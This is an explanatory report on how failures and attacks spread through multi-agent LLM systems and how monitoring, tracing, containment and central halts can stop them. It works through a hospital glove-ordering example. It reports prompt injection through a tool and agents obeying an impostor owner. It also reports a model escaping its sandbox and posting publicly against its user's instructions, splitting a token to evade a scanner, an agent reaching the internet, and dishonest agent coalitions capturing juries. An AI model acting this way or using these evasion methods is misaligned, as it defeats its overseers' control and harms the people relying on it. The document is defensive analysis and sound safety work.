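One likely reason is that an agent given only a narrow task can't see the harmful purpose it serves. *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (Arora, Joel and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that continued after its coordinator recognised a request as malicious, and another agent carried out the step it was given. In a different system, one agent refused the request, so the coordinator passed it to a second agent, which complied. The four browser specialists that communicated directly could all see the whole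 request, which may explain why they refused more often.

The attacker in Hagag and colleagues' study was the user, so these results don't show how well groups of agents resist prompt injection. The choice of model also mattered at least as much as the arrangement of roles. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser requests and none of the harmful programming requests under any arrangement.

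Most other attacks lack a comparison with a single agent. Yang and colleagues found 21 evaluations where this comparison would have made sense, but only six included it. The other 15 can show that an attack works on a group, but not that it would have failed against one agent.

There is also evidence that separating roles limits damage. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, put a planner, a policy gate, an executor and an auditor between an agent and the computer it controlled. The gate received each proposed action in a structured form, and each approval allowed only that exact action, once. Attack success fell from 98.3% in a version that carried out the agent's actions directly to 7.7% with the separated roles, although the system also wrongly refused 11.1% of legitimate actions. This comparison shows the value of an independent check, not of having more agents.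 Such a check might still approve the glove theft if it relied on the false note in the order file.

Links between agents can also help defenders. In the Agents of Chaos study, one agent warned another that a researcher was manipulating it, and the two agreed on a safety policy. Another researcher later exploited the agents' willingness to share warnings by posing as the owner of an agent named Ash and telling it to warn everyone about a dangerous person. Ash emailed the false accusation to its whole contact list.

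## Can monitoring detect a failure that no single agent shows?

Monitoring can detect such a failure, but only if it compares the records of several agents. In the carton mix-up, neither the hospital's order for 400 boxes of gloves nor the supplier's shipment of 4,000 was unusual by itself. Hu and Wang (2026) proved in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* that if every message looks like ordinary traffic, no monitor that reads one message at a time can detect a harm that exists only in the combined result.

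### What a monitor needs to record

Reid and colleagues recommend logging the whole chain of execution, including each agent's actions, handoffs, intermediate outputs and relevant context. In the glove theft that began with the delivery-tracking service, each kind of record would reveal a different part of what happened:

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Messages | No clerk ever wrote to the purchasing agent about the new account |
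| Tool calls, with their results | The tracking service returned an instruction among its delivery dates |
| Changes to shared files | The sales agent wrote the note that carried a clerk's name |
| The origin of each claim | The account number came from the tracking service |
| Delegation | Who allowed the payments agent to pay, and up to what amount |

Each copy of an agent also needs its own permanent identifier. Without one, a log might show that one of the hospital's ten ward agents split an order into half-boxes, but not which one. Reid and colleagues also suggest logging how an agent interpreted a message. An entry such as "400 cartons" in the sales agent's log could have exposed the mix-up before the gloves left the warehouse.

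A claim's origin is especially easy to lose because agents rewrite what they read. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Cao and Dou, 2026) proposes sending each claim with its source, its evidence, a note on whether the evidence supports it, and a history of how it was passed on. This might have helped in the AI Village, where agents spent four days searching for an invented contact list. Reid and colleagues think a tag showing who created the file and on what evidence would have distinguished the empty file from a real list. The other agents would still have had to pay attention to the tag.

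### Why complete logs may not identify the cause

Attribution means working out which agents and people caused an outcome. Reid and colleagues describe three ways it can fail. The record may have gaps. It may be complete but too tangled for anyone to find the decisive step. Or there may be no decisive step, because many reasonable actions caused the harm together. Better records help with the first two problems. In the third case, an investigator can only name the whole group of agents, so Reid and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which people will answer for the system.

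Gaps in the records are likely when agents have different owners. The hospital, the supplier and the payments company each keep their own log, and the logs may not use the same order numbers or agent names. Reid and colleagues propose a shared system of identities and a shared log that reveals any tampering, with each organisation signing its own agents' records. The supplier could not then disown a record it had signed, though the record could still be wrong.

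Shared logins cause a similar problem inside one organisation. OpenAI's agents all used the same login for the package server, so nobody could tell from the login alone which agent had posted a message.

An agent's own account of its actions is also unreliable. The reasoning a model writes down can differ from the strategy it follows, although Reid and colleagues still consider this text one of the best ways to understand an agent's decisions. Logs kept by the agent's software list tool calls, but a tool call can start other programs that the logs don't cover. *Agent-Warden* (2026) describes software that records programs and file changes from the kernel, the core of the operating system, which runs beneath the agent's software. Such a record could show that a program changed the order file, but not what the agent was trying to achieve.

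Even a complete trace only lists events. Xie and colleagues point out that errors are hard to trace because they spread and grow through messages that depend on one another. Yang and colleagues found that 20 of 44 security evaluations recorded full traces, but only one of those also reported which events depended on which. They add that a map of dependencies doesn't prove causation. To test for causation, an investigator would have to replay the run without the suspected step and see whether the harm still occurs.

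### Five monitoring designs

| Design | What it can detect | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules at handoffs | Missing fields, impossible values, forbidden actions | Wrong values that look plausible | Staff time to write and update the rules |
| Statistical alarms | Departures from past behaviour | Faults that were already in the baseline | A period of normal data, and a new baseline after each planned change |
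| Tracking of origins | Untrusted information that influences a sensitive action | Mistakes from trusted sources | Detailed logs and extra model calls |
| Anomaly detection on the graph of agents | Unusual patterns across several agents | Harm that resembles normal traffic | Access to all the messages, and retraining when the system changes |
| A model that judges traces | Results that don't fit the original request | Mistakes that the judge shares with the agents | Model use that grows with the length of the trace |

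Rules are usually the cheapest of these. Ordinary software could have stopped the carton mix-up by checking the total. But somebody has to foresee the mistake, and a crude rule can stop a lot of honest work. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* reports that detection based on keywords produced systematic false alarms. A rule that held every message containing "new account" would have the same problem. (The software that Xie and colleagues put between agents is more flexible, because it compares each claim with a record of confirmed facts.)

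Statistical alarms need no list of possible mistakes, and they can reveal a change in the group that is too small to notice in any one agent. Suppose that each of the hospital's ten wards normally orders 100 boxes of gloves a month, with a standard deviation of 10. One month, every ward orders 110. Each order is one standard deviation above average, which happens by chance about one month in six, so an alarm on a single ward should stay silent. But the total is 1,100 instead of 1,000. If the wards' orders vary independently, the standard deviation of the total is

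10 × √10 ≈ 32

The total is therefore about 3.2 standard deviations above average, which would happen by chance in fewer than one month in 1,000.

The calculation would be different if the wards' orders usually rose and fell together, as they might during flu seasons. If the orders were perfectly correlated, the standard deviation of the total would be 100, and a total of 1,100 boxes would be unremarkable. The baseline must therefore include how the agents vary together. Like the Agent Stability Index, this kind of alarm doesn't show whether a change is harmful or welcome.

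### Tracking where information came from

Security engineers have long marked data from untrusted sources and followed the marks through a program, a method called taint tracking. In an ordinary program, the tracker can follow a value from one memory location to the next, but a language model may summarise or translate the data, or act on it without repeating any of it.

One response is to attach labels to the data and enforce them as the agent runs. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes a system called FIDES that labels data by how confidential and how trustworthy it is. Another response is to reconstruct the path afterwards. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, built an auditor called NeuroTaint that works in three steps:

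1. It uses the logs to build a graph that connects outside sources, through tool calls and saved memories, to sensitive actions such as sending an email.
2. It compares the wording and meaning of each sensitive action with those of the sources, so that it can recognise a paraphrase.
3. If it finds no match, it tests whether the agent would still have acted the same way with neutral text in place of the source.

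The third step covers sources that change an agent's decision without leaving any text behind. In one test case, a planted search result told an agent to send its findings to an outside address before running any code. The agent normally ran code next, but it sent the findings instead. NeuroTaint detected the influence because the agent no longer sent the findings when the search result was neutral. The graph also persists between sessions, so NeuroTaint can connect a document an agent read on Monday to a report it wrote on Thursday.

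Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios based on 20 real agent frameworks. It found 93.5% of the cases where untrusted information had influenced a sensitive action, missing 13, and raised 16 false alarms. These figures imply that about 200 scenarios had no such influence, and that NeuroTaint raised a false alarm on 8% of them. Its F1 score, which combines the share of cases found with the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES.

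Cai and colleagues wrote the test scenarios themselves, around the same three types of information flow that NeuroTaint was designed to detect, so its large lead over FIDES partly reflects the choice of test. They report that NeuroTaint also worked on two established benchmarks. The audit adds an average of only 0.25 seconds for each unit of execution, but it runs after the event, so it could help the hospital explain a stolen payment but not stop it.

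Yang and colleagues mention a similar proposal, semantic taint propagation, which attaches tracking information to new data that agents derive from old data. They consider rewritten text one of the harder things for such systems to control. Tracking would also have done little about the carton mix-up, because the wrong total came from a supplier the hospital trusted.

### Anomalies in the graph of agents

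*SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks messages before the receiving agent can act on them. The monitor represents the system as a graph, with a node for each agent and an arrow for each channel. It converts each agent's role, memory, tools and history into a list of numbers. When a message arrives, the monitor adds it to the recipient's numbers, and a small neural network estimates how the effect would spread to the other agents.

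Another network, trained only on normal runs, then tries to reconstruct the result. It is good at reconstructing familiar patterns, so a large error suggests that something is abnormal. The threshold for an alarm is

median error + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD

MAD is the median distance between the normal errors and their own median, and multiplying it by 1.4826 converts it to the scale of a standard deviation. If the normal errors have a median of 10 and a MAD of 2, the monitor raises an alarm above 18.9. The monitor applies one threshold to individual agents and another to the whole system. It then blocks a suspicious message from outside, or has the sender rewrite one that was altered in transit.

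Most of the tests used eight agents running on GPT-4o mini, with three attacks at a time, and averaged the results over four network shapes. The strongest of six rival methods, XG-Guard, looks for suspicious agents after they have produced their output:

| Attack | Success with no defence | Success with XG-Guard | Success with SAIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 19.3% | 9.1% | 8.5% |
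| Attack through a tool | 54.1% | 17.5% | 9.6% |
| Poisoned memory | 51.2% | 39.0% | 3.4% |
| Messages altered on the way | 14.0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Average | 34.6% | 16.5% | 5.4% |

SAIGuard's advantage comes mainly from its results on poisoned memory and tool attacks. Its training included no examples of attacks, which is encouraging, but all four types of attack tested came from published research, and the tests didn't include an attacker trying to evade SAIGuard specifically. The monitored system's accuracy on its tasks also rose, from 64% to 90%. That gain may be hard to match in practice, because when SAIGuard detected a malicious prompt, the researchers' software replaced it with a harmless one, which an operator might not have ready.

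Shi and colleagues use a small pilot with six agents to argue for monitoring the whole system. After an attack on one agent, no agent's state differed from a normal run by more than 3%, but the state of the whole system differed by 51.78%. They conclude that small changes build up as agents communicate.

The comparison may exaggerate the effect, though. Suppose one agent's state is 100, another's is −96, and the system's state is their sum, 4. If the first agent's state rises by 2% to 102, the sum rises by 50% to 6. If Shi and colleagues added or averaged the agents' states, a gap as large as theirs could arise only if those states nearly cancelled out in the same way.

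When they also removed the part of SAIGuard that simulates how a message would spread, its F1 score for detecting poisoned memory fell only from 98.7% to 96.0%, so most of the detection didn't depend on predicting what would happen between agents. The tests are good evidence that SAIGuard can find harmful messages, but much weaker evidence that it can find a failure in which every message is harmless.

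### A model that reads the whole trace

An organisation can also give a language model the original request and the full trace, then ask it whether the result makes sense. Such a judge might notice that 4,000 boxes is too many for this hospital, even if nobody had written a rule about it. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues found in *Semantic Intent Fragmentation* that agents could produce plans that broke a company's policies even though every subtask passed its own check. A judge that read the whole plan, combined with tracking of origins, caught these plans.

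A judge can share the agents' mistakes, especially if it runs on the same model. Reid and colleagues also warn that judges can be too agreeable, and that agents trained on a judge's scores may learn to exploit its weaknesses. Using a different model for the judge should reduce the shared mistakes, and ordinary software is better for anything it can check exactly, such as a total.

Every design that compares several agents needs someone to collect their records in one place. Yang and colleagues point out that this concentrates sensitive information, and that a monitor with a wide view may have to work from less detailed logs than one that watches a few agents closely. The hospital and its supplier may not want to show each other their full records, so a marketplace that both use might be better placed to run the monitor.

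### A thousand alarms a day

A monitor that is accurate in a test can still produce mostly false alarms, because harmful messages are rare in ordinary use. Suppose that a company's agents send 200,000 messages a day, of which 20 are harmful. A monitor detects 95% of the harmful messages and raises a false alarm on 0.5% of the others:

- True alarms: 0.95 × 20 = 19
- False alarms: 0.005 × 199,980 ≈ 1,000

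Only 19 of about 1,019 alarms are real, or 1.9%. Detecting more of the harmful messages would barely change this, whereas reducing the false alarms would change it a lot:

| Monitor | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 19 | 1,000 | 1.9% |
| Detects every harmful message | 20 | 1,000 | 2.0% |
| Raises false alarms on only 0.05% of messages | 19 | 100 | 16% |
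| Original monitor, plus a second check that keeps 95% of true alarms and 5% of false ones | 18 | 50 | 27% |

The same arithmetic applies to SAIGuard. In tests for poisoned memory, 98.4% of its alarms were correct, but attacks were very common in those tests. If three of every eight inputs were attacks, the results imply a false alarm rate of about 1%. At that rate, if only 20 of 200,000 messages were harmful, SAIGuard would raise about 2,000 false alarms, and only about 1% of all its alarms would be correct.

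### When people can't keep up

If each alarm takes five minutes to review, 1,019 alarms take 85 hours, a full day's work for eleven people. According to Reid and colleagues, overloaded reviewers tend to start trusting the automated output, approve requests by reflex, and eventually lose the skills they would need to notice a mistake. This can go on for a long time before a serious failure gets through. People may also investigate an alarm without acting on it, as when OpenAI's responders let the run continue after the alert of 27 June 2026.

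Staged review reduces the load on human reviewers. Software can handle low-risk, easily reversed decisions, while people review those that are irreversible, unusual or costly. The second check in the table is another form of staging. Its benefit depends on the two checks making different mistakes, so running the same model twice would probably help much less.

Random sampling can reveal common faults that never trigger an alarm, but it is unlikely to catch rare ones. If 1% of messages contain a fault, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). In the example above, the monitor misses one harmful message among about 199,000 that raise no alarm, and a reviewer who reads 1,000 of these at random has a 0.5% chance of finding it. The hospital would do better to check every payment to a new account and sample the rest.

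Reid and colleagues also recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. When alarms exceed that limit, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Tools that search and group the traces can make each review faster. Reviewers also need the authority to stop an agent so they can act on the problems they find.

An organisation can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting some itself. If the hospital's clerks catch 75% of planted errors under their normal workload, and the monitor detects 95% of harmful messages, together they stop about 71% (0.95 × 0.75), or about 14 of the 20 harmful messages a day. This assumes that real errors are as easy to recognise as planted ones.

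### Testing the whole system before release

Organisations often test their agents one at a time, so failures that appear only after several agents have interacted for a while are left for monitoring to catch after release. Reid and colleagues call this an evaluation gap. They recommend testing all the agents together in a sandbox, in the arrangement the organisation plans to use, and starting with few agents and few permitted actions.

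The testers then create faults on purpose. They can make an agent unavailable, delay a reply, corrupt a result or make two tools return contradictory results, and check whether the system contains the fault, amplifies it or recovers. For the glove order, they could build a supplier's agent that reads every quantity as a number of cartons and see whether anything stops the payment.

The number of possible tests grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each agent can be normal, slow, wrong or unavailable, three agents have 4³ = 64 combinations, while ten have more than a million. Testing each combination once isn't enough, because the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. It takes about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in one run out of 1,000.

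Testing is even harder when other organisations own some of the agents. Reid and colleagues suggest that participants in a shared marketplace test their agents together. Where this isn't possible, the hospital can build its own imitations of suppliers' agents, but the test then depends on the hospital's guesses about how those agents behave. The test would leave out the supplier that sells by the carton if nobody at the hospital had thought of that possibility.

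Published tests offer little help with systems whose agents change. Of the 44 evaluations that Yang and colleagues examined, 42 kept the same agents throughout, and the other two let agents create new ones only to a limited extent, under a single administrator. A hospital that buys from new suppliers every week would need to repeat its own tests as the suppliers change.

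## What designs limit the spread of a failure, and who can apply them?

Monitoring and testing miss some failures, so organisations also need containment, meaning designs that limit how far a failure spreads and how much harm it does. A failure spreads when one agent's bad output reaches another, the second agent accepts it and acts on it, and the results last long enough to cause further failures. Each design interrupts a different step in this sequence.

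| Design | What it interrupts | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured handoffs | The next agent's acceptance of a bad message | Agreeing on a format and maintaining it | A wrong value in the right field |
| Least privilege and expiring permissions | The harm an agent can do once it has failed | Refused work, and staff time to renew permissions | The harmful action is part of the agent's job |
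| Isolation of memory and tools | The number of agents that a failure can reach | Agents can't reuse one another's work | A forgotten shared service still links the agents |
| Rate limits | The speed of each round | Delays at busy times | Harm that stays under the limit |
| Circuit breakers | A link that keeps producing faults | Good work stops after a false trip | Faults that nobody counts |
| Quarantine | Contact with one suspect agent | The loss of that agent's work | Its old messages and notes stay in use |
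| Rollback | Damage left in files and memories | The loss of good work since the last saved version | Payments and copies outside the system |
| Diverse models | Simultaneous failures | More models to buy and test | Different models make the same mistake |
| Central halt | Everything at once | All work stops | Nobody gives the order in time |

In the branching model, structured handoffs lower p, the chance that a reader accepts an error. Isolation, circuit breakers and quarantine lower k, the number of readers. A rate limit changes neither, so the error can still reach as many agents, but it spreads more slowly and people have longer to stop it.

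### Designs that researchers have tested on agents

Structured handoffs are among the designs best supported by evidence. They restored the accuracy of Barrak's mixed pipelines on programming questions and stopped the last few successful attacks in the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues. A structured glove order would have a field for the unit, so ordinary software could flag a mismatch between 400 cartons and 400 boxes. A structured format wouldn't have prevented the theft, because the criminal's account number was in the right field and had the right number of digits.

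Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. Its main advantage is that ordinary software can enforce it, even if the model's information is missing or wrong. In the experiment by Ying and colleagues, agents whose summaries no longer contained a rule still couldn't break it if they lacked the necessary tool. Jing's separation of roles also stopped most attacks, but it refused about one legitimate action in nine.

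Permissions should also expire. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend explicit expiry times for anything an agent delegates, a record of who granted what, and a ban on agents changing their own privileges. An expiry time would have helped the hospital when the supplier changed banks. If the clerk's exception had been a permission set in ordinary software to expire on Friday, the purchasing agent's old note would have had no effect in May.

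Least privilege can't remove the permissions an agent needs for its job, so the payments agent must still be able to pay. The hospital can restrict it to $2,400 an order (400 boxes at the $6 limit) and to accounts on an approved list, but someone still has to decide which accounts to approve.

Isolation keeps agents' memories, tools and working spaces apart. In *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) think partitioned memory and separate privileges may be more durable than filtering prompts. They distinguish five boundaries where isolation can fail: between the user and the agent, the agent and its tools, its decisions and its actions, one agent and another, and the whole system and its surroundings. They classify a failure by the boundary that broke first. Under this scheme, the glove theft is a tool failure because it began with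 the delivery-tracking service, even though the money left through the payments agent.

ASD's ACSC and its partners describe an agent that sorts customer-support tickets using a scheduling tool from another company. An attacker who takes over the tool can move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds, because the organisation hasn't separated the agents properly. Stronger boundaries would have limited the attacker to the support tickets.

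How well isolation works depends on how hard the agent tries to get out. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work for very long periods. Earlier models gave up when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but this one spent an hour looking for a hole, found one, and posted its results publicly on GitHub, although its user had told it to post them only to Slack. In another case, a scanner detected a login token and blocked the model, which then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them where the scanner couldn't detect them. An organisation that tested its sandbox with an older model may therefore know little about how well it will contain a newer one.

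The case for mixing different models is weaker because they often make the same mistakes, and the mixed teams that Kim and colleagues tested gained little or did worse. A cheaper option is to use a different model only for the checker, where a shared mistake would do the most harm.

### Designs borrowed from ordinary software

Rate limits, quarantine, rollback and circuit breakers are much older than language-model agents. The case for using them on agents still rests largely on experience with other kinds of software.

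A rate limit restricts how much an agent can do in a given time. If the hospital normally pays the supplier $8,000 a day, a daily cap of $10,000 would stop a mistaken $20,000 payment immediately. It would also limit the loss from a fault that goes unnoticed for five working days to $50,000. But a thief who takes $2,000 a day would not exceed the cap. Limits on messages and tool calls are useful too, because agents can overload a system without anyone attacking it. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe agents that keep replanning and passing vague tasks to one another until the system runs short of resources.

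Quarantine cuts off one suspect agent while the others carry on. The hospital would have to cancel the agent's logins and stop other agents from relying on what it had already written. Otherwise its errors would keep spreading through the order file after the agent had stopped. Copies of the agent may also have the same fault, as OpenAI found when other agents rebuilt the message board on its package server.

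Rollback returns a system to a saved version that worked. Jing and colleagues point out that this becomes much harder once several agents share memory and pass messages. If the hospital finds a false account number on Thursday and restores Monday's order file, it loses the correct orders from Tuesday and Wednesday. The purchasing agent still has its note that the false account is genuine, and may enter it again. The hospital needs saved versions of the file and of every agent's memory from the same moment, and it may also have to ask the supplier for a saved version.

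Nobody can roll back what has left the system. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post that its model had made without permission, but other people competing on the same benchmark had already seen and used the method, as had another company's model, Claude Opus 4.7, which credited the post in its entry. The spread was harmless because the method was a real improvement, but a stolen password would have spread the same way.

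### A circuit breaker for the hospital's orders

A circuit breaker is ordinary software that counts the faults on a link and cuts the link when there are too many. After a pause, it lets one request through as a test and restores the link if the test succeeds. Unlike a check on each order, it responds to a pattern of faults, and cutting the link stops even orders that look fine.

Suppose the hospital now also buys gowns and masks from the glove supplier, placing four $2,000 orders each weekday. The payments agent pays for each order within a minute, the supplier ships once it is paid, and a storeroom scanner counts each delivery the next morning. A count that doesn't match the order is a fault. The breaker trips after three faults in a week and stops all payments to the supplier.

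On Tuesday the supplier updates its sales agent, which starts reading every quantity as cartons of ten. That day's four orders cost $20,000 each instead of $2,000, and the payments agent pays all of them. On Wednesday morning the scanner reports the third wrong delivery and the breaker trips. The hospital has overpaid by 4 × $18,000, or $72,000. If the fault had lasted five working days, the overpayment would have been $360,000.

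On Thursday the breaker lets one order through while a clerk watches. The delivery is wrong again, so payments stay off and the clerk calls the supplier.

A more sensitive breaker would not have saved the $72,000, because all four payments left before the first delivery arrived. A breaker can't act until someone or something detects a fault. The hospital would have lost nothing if it had paid only after counting each delivery, but the supplier would have had to agree to ship before being paid.

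#### When the breaker trips by mistake

Even if every agent works perfectly, the scanner might miscount 2% of deliveries. The chance of three or more miscounts in a week of 20 orders is only 0.7%, but the weeks add up:

1 − (1 − 0.007)⁵² ≈ 31%

The hospital can therefore expect a false trip about once every three years. Requiring more faults to trip the breaker would make false trips rarer, but the breaker would miss more real problems. The last column below shows how often the breaker would catch a subtler problem, in which one delivery in five fails the count.

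| Faults in a week that trip the breaker | Chance of a false trip in a year | Chance of catching the subtler problem within a week |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 93% |
| 3 | 31% | 79% |
| 4 | 3% | 59% |

In a normal month, a false trip does little harm because the storeroom holds two months of gloves and staff can order by telephone while a clerk checks the scanner. During an outbreak, the wards might use up that stock in a week and triple their orders to 60. With the same 2% of miscounts, the chance of a false trip rises from 0.7% to 12% a week, making the breaker about 17 times as likely to stop glove orders by mistake when the hospital most needs gloves.

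Setting the threshold as a share of orders would correct the calculation, but the hospital also needs a way to keep buying while the breaker is tripped. An emergency budget that a clerk can release by hand would be enough. Switching automatically to a second supplier instead can cause another cascade. If 100 hospitals use the same scanner software and a bad update trips all their breakers on the same morning, they will all send their orders to the second supplier, which can't fill them. An attacker who learned how to produce false faults could cause this deliberately.

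The breaker would also have missed the glove theft. The supplier shipped 400 boxes and the scanner counted 400, so no fault appeared until the supplier complained that it had never received the money.

OpenAI has tried something similar on single agents. After the incidents with its long-running model, it built a monitor that follows a whole session and pauses it if the model seems to be getting around a limit. The user can resume the session if the alarm was false. When OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and those they missed were of low severity. The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since tuned it to interrupt less. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI gives no figures for misses or false pauses, which makes it hard to compare with other designs.

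### Juries that expel cheats

The honest agents in Google DeepMind's first experiment could complain about false proofs but not remove them. In *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, posted on 4 December 2026, DeepMind tested a remedy in which juries of agents could retract a proof and expel the agent that had submitted it. Retraction is a form of rollback and expulsion is a form of quarantine, so the study also tested both designs on a large group of agents.

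According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries*, the researchers kept the earlier number of agents and conjectures but now ran most of the agents on two Gemini 4 models, Hydrogen and Argon. They ran more than 200 simulations under 37 conditions. Without the new powers, 44% to 50% of proofs were fraudulent. With them, the agents retracted every fraudulent proof, expelled every offender and punished no honest agent, although nobody had specifically told them to watch one another.

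When about half of the agents were dishonest and worked together, they could take over the juries and use them to expel honest agents. Independent juries and juries of designated "police" agents resisted this better.

Juries become unsafe once a dishonest bloc reaches half of the agents, because making them larger no longer helps. If each jury is a random sample of the agents and decides by majority, a bloc of 30% controls about 16% of juries of five but under 3% of juries of 21. A bloc of 50% controls half of the juries whatever their size. Larger juries increase the control of a bloc of 60%, from 68% of juries of five to 83% of juries of 21. Each wrongful expulsion also increases the bloc's share of the agents. If 50 dishonest agents expel ten of the 50 honest ones, their share rises from 50% to 56%.

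An attacker who has to compromise agents one at a time probably won't reach half of them. But agents that share a model can all go wrong together, as nearly all of them did in one of Vaid's experiments after seeing a single cheat accepted. An agent that cheats won't necessarily vote to protect others that cheat, but a jury drawn from the same group is a poor safeguard once cheating has spread through that group.

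Mathematical proofs are also unusually easy to judge, because a juror can spot an error, such as a redefined symbol, by reading the proof. A jury that examined the glove order would find that $5 a box was a fair price, but it would have to look outside the file to learn how many boxes the hospital needed.

### What OpenAI changed by November 2026

OpenAI gave the most detailed public account of containment at an AI developer in its response to the July attack on Hugging Face. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages: research, use by staff, and release to the public. At the research stage, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm.

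OpenAI now trains its frontier models without a live internet connection. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's published safety measures, three barriers surround each agent. A sandbox limits what the agent may do, a virtual machine separates its work from the physical computer, and a network boundary cuts the cluster off from the internet.

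OpenAI also keeps testing these barriers by having groups of its strongest models try to get through them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, lists three kinds of findings: escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication between tasks that should have been isolated. The last is the problem behind the July message board. It is reassuring that OpenAI now looks for such channels, but its models still found them.

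#### From two and a half hours to 35 seconds

An escape on 20 September showed why OpenAI also needed a faster way to stop its agents. An agent in a training task found a gap in the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. A monitor detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. But the agent ran for two and a half hours, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*. The kill switch had failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, and added blocks at two independent layers.

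Its central halt, described in OpenAI's *Control Room*, stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains the steps:

1. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model in training.
2. If it finds a serious problem, it sends the job's identifier to Control Room.
3. When the job next asks for output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
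4. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses.

The software keeps a temporary copy of each permission, which causes the delay of up to 35 seconds. OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay. The halt doesn't depend on the program a researcher wrote for the job, so it works even if the researcher forgot to include an off switch.

Control Room fails closed, meaning that if it breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses every request from the jobs it covers until the service returns. An attacker can't free the agents by disabling the halt, but one fault can stop all of OpenAI's frontier research. That is a reasonable trade for a laboratory, but a hospital might not accept it for the agents that order its blood supplies.

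The 35 seconds also covers only the last step, the halt itself. In September, about 18 minutes of detection and review would still have come first. OpenAI now stops a job automatically, without waiting for a person, when it detects that a model has reached the internet. But a fast halt doesn't help if nobody orders it, and nobody did before the Hugging Face attack. Stopping a model's output also doesn't recall messages it has sent or end a program it has started on someone else's computer.

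The strict isolation ends when OpenAI's staff start using a model in their work. The model can then reach the internet, the company's Slack and its source code. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk and relies more on alignment, automatic filters and monitoring. Most companies that deploy agents are in a similar position, because an agent that can't reach their systems can't do much for them. These companies can copy the central halt more easily than the offline training.

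### Who can apply each design?

OpenAI could make these changes because it owned every agent involved. A hospital that shares an order file with a supplier can't halt the supplier's agent, and one that buys on the open web may not know whom to ask. The three governance tiers therefore determine which designs are available:

| Design | One owner | Several owners with shared rules | Open environment |
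|---|---|---|---|
| Structured handoffs | The owner sets the format | The owners or their marketplace agree on one | Only voluntary standards |
| Least privilege | The owner, for every agent | Each owner, for its own agents | Each owner, for its own agents |
| Cutting a link | The owner | Either side, or the marketplace | Either side, for its own link only |
| Quarantine | The owner | The marketplace, if its rules allow it | Nobody, for the whole network |
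| Rollback | The owner, inside its own systems | All the affected owners together | Nobody, for the whole network |
| Halt | The owner | Each owner separately, or the marketplace for trades made through it | Nobody |

#### One owner

A single owner can use every design in the table, so its failures tend to be organisational. The owner may not know that two of its agents share a server, or the person on call may lack the authority to stop them. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend keeping a register of agents, refusing access to any agent or key that isn't on it, and regularly comparing it with the agents that are running. They also want the people who design or operate the system, not the agent, to decide which actions need human approval.

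#### Several owners

When agents have different owners, each owner has to decide to halt its own. To contain a failure together, the hospital, the supplier and the payments company need to agree beforehand on at least three things: shared identities, compatible logs and rules for incidents. The first two, which are also necessary for monitoring, let the hospital tell the supplier which agent to stop and let all three organizations find the affected orders. The rules might require the supplier to report a compromised agent within an hour, let the marketplace suspend it for a day without proof, and specify who pays for the gloves if the suspension turns out to be a mistake.

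Giving a marketplace these powers creates a new problem, because the marketplace may have agents of its own. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) tested this in a simulated society of AI agents, where the central host belonged to one of the organisations it supervised. The host protected the other organisations only while it was honest. When its organisation cheated, the host let 71 of that organisation's crimes through. It rejected all 42 complaints against its own agents and upheld all 55 of its own false reports against innocent agents. The other agents did nothing to protect themselves from the host.

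All the agents in this simulation used the same model, the researchers had prompted a single agent to commit most of the crimes, and the runs were fairly short, so the exact numbers mean little. Regardless of the numbers, anyone who can quarantine an agent can quarantine an honest one. This risk and the captured juries suggest that owners should keep copies of the logs that the host can't change, and should be able to appeal to someone outside the marketplace.

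*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes another design, which needs no central host. An agent that sees a breach reports it, and once someone has verified the breach, every organisation that deals with the offending agent restricts those dealings. The restrictions match the seriousness of the breach and end when the agent's owner has put things right. The design is modelled on a band of hunters who shunned one member, Cephu, until he rejoined the group. The hospital, for example, might accept only small orders from a supplier whose agent had misstated a quantity. The paper leaves open whether disapproval from other agents changes an agent's behaviour, but the smaller orders would limit the harm even if it doesn't.

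#### Open environments

On the open web, the hospital can still restrict its own agents and refuse to deal with strangers, but it can't control other organizations' agents. If it discovers that the delivery-tracking service contains a planted instruction, it can stop using the service, but it has no list of the other buyers whose agents read the same page and no authority to quarantine those agents. Similarly, the moderator of the German wiki could delete the agents' pages but couldn't stop the agents from writing more.

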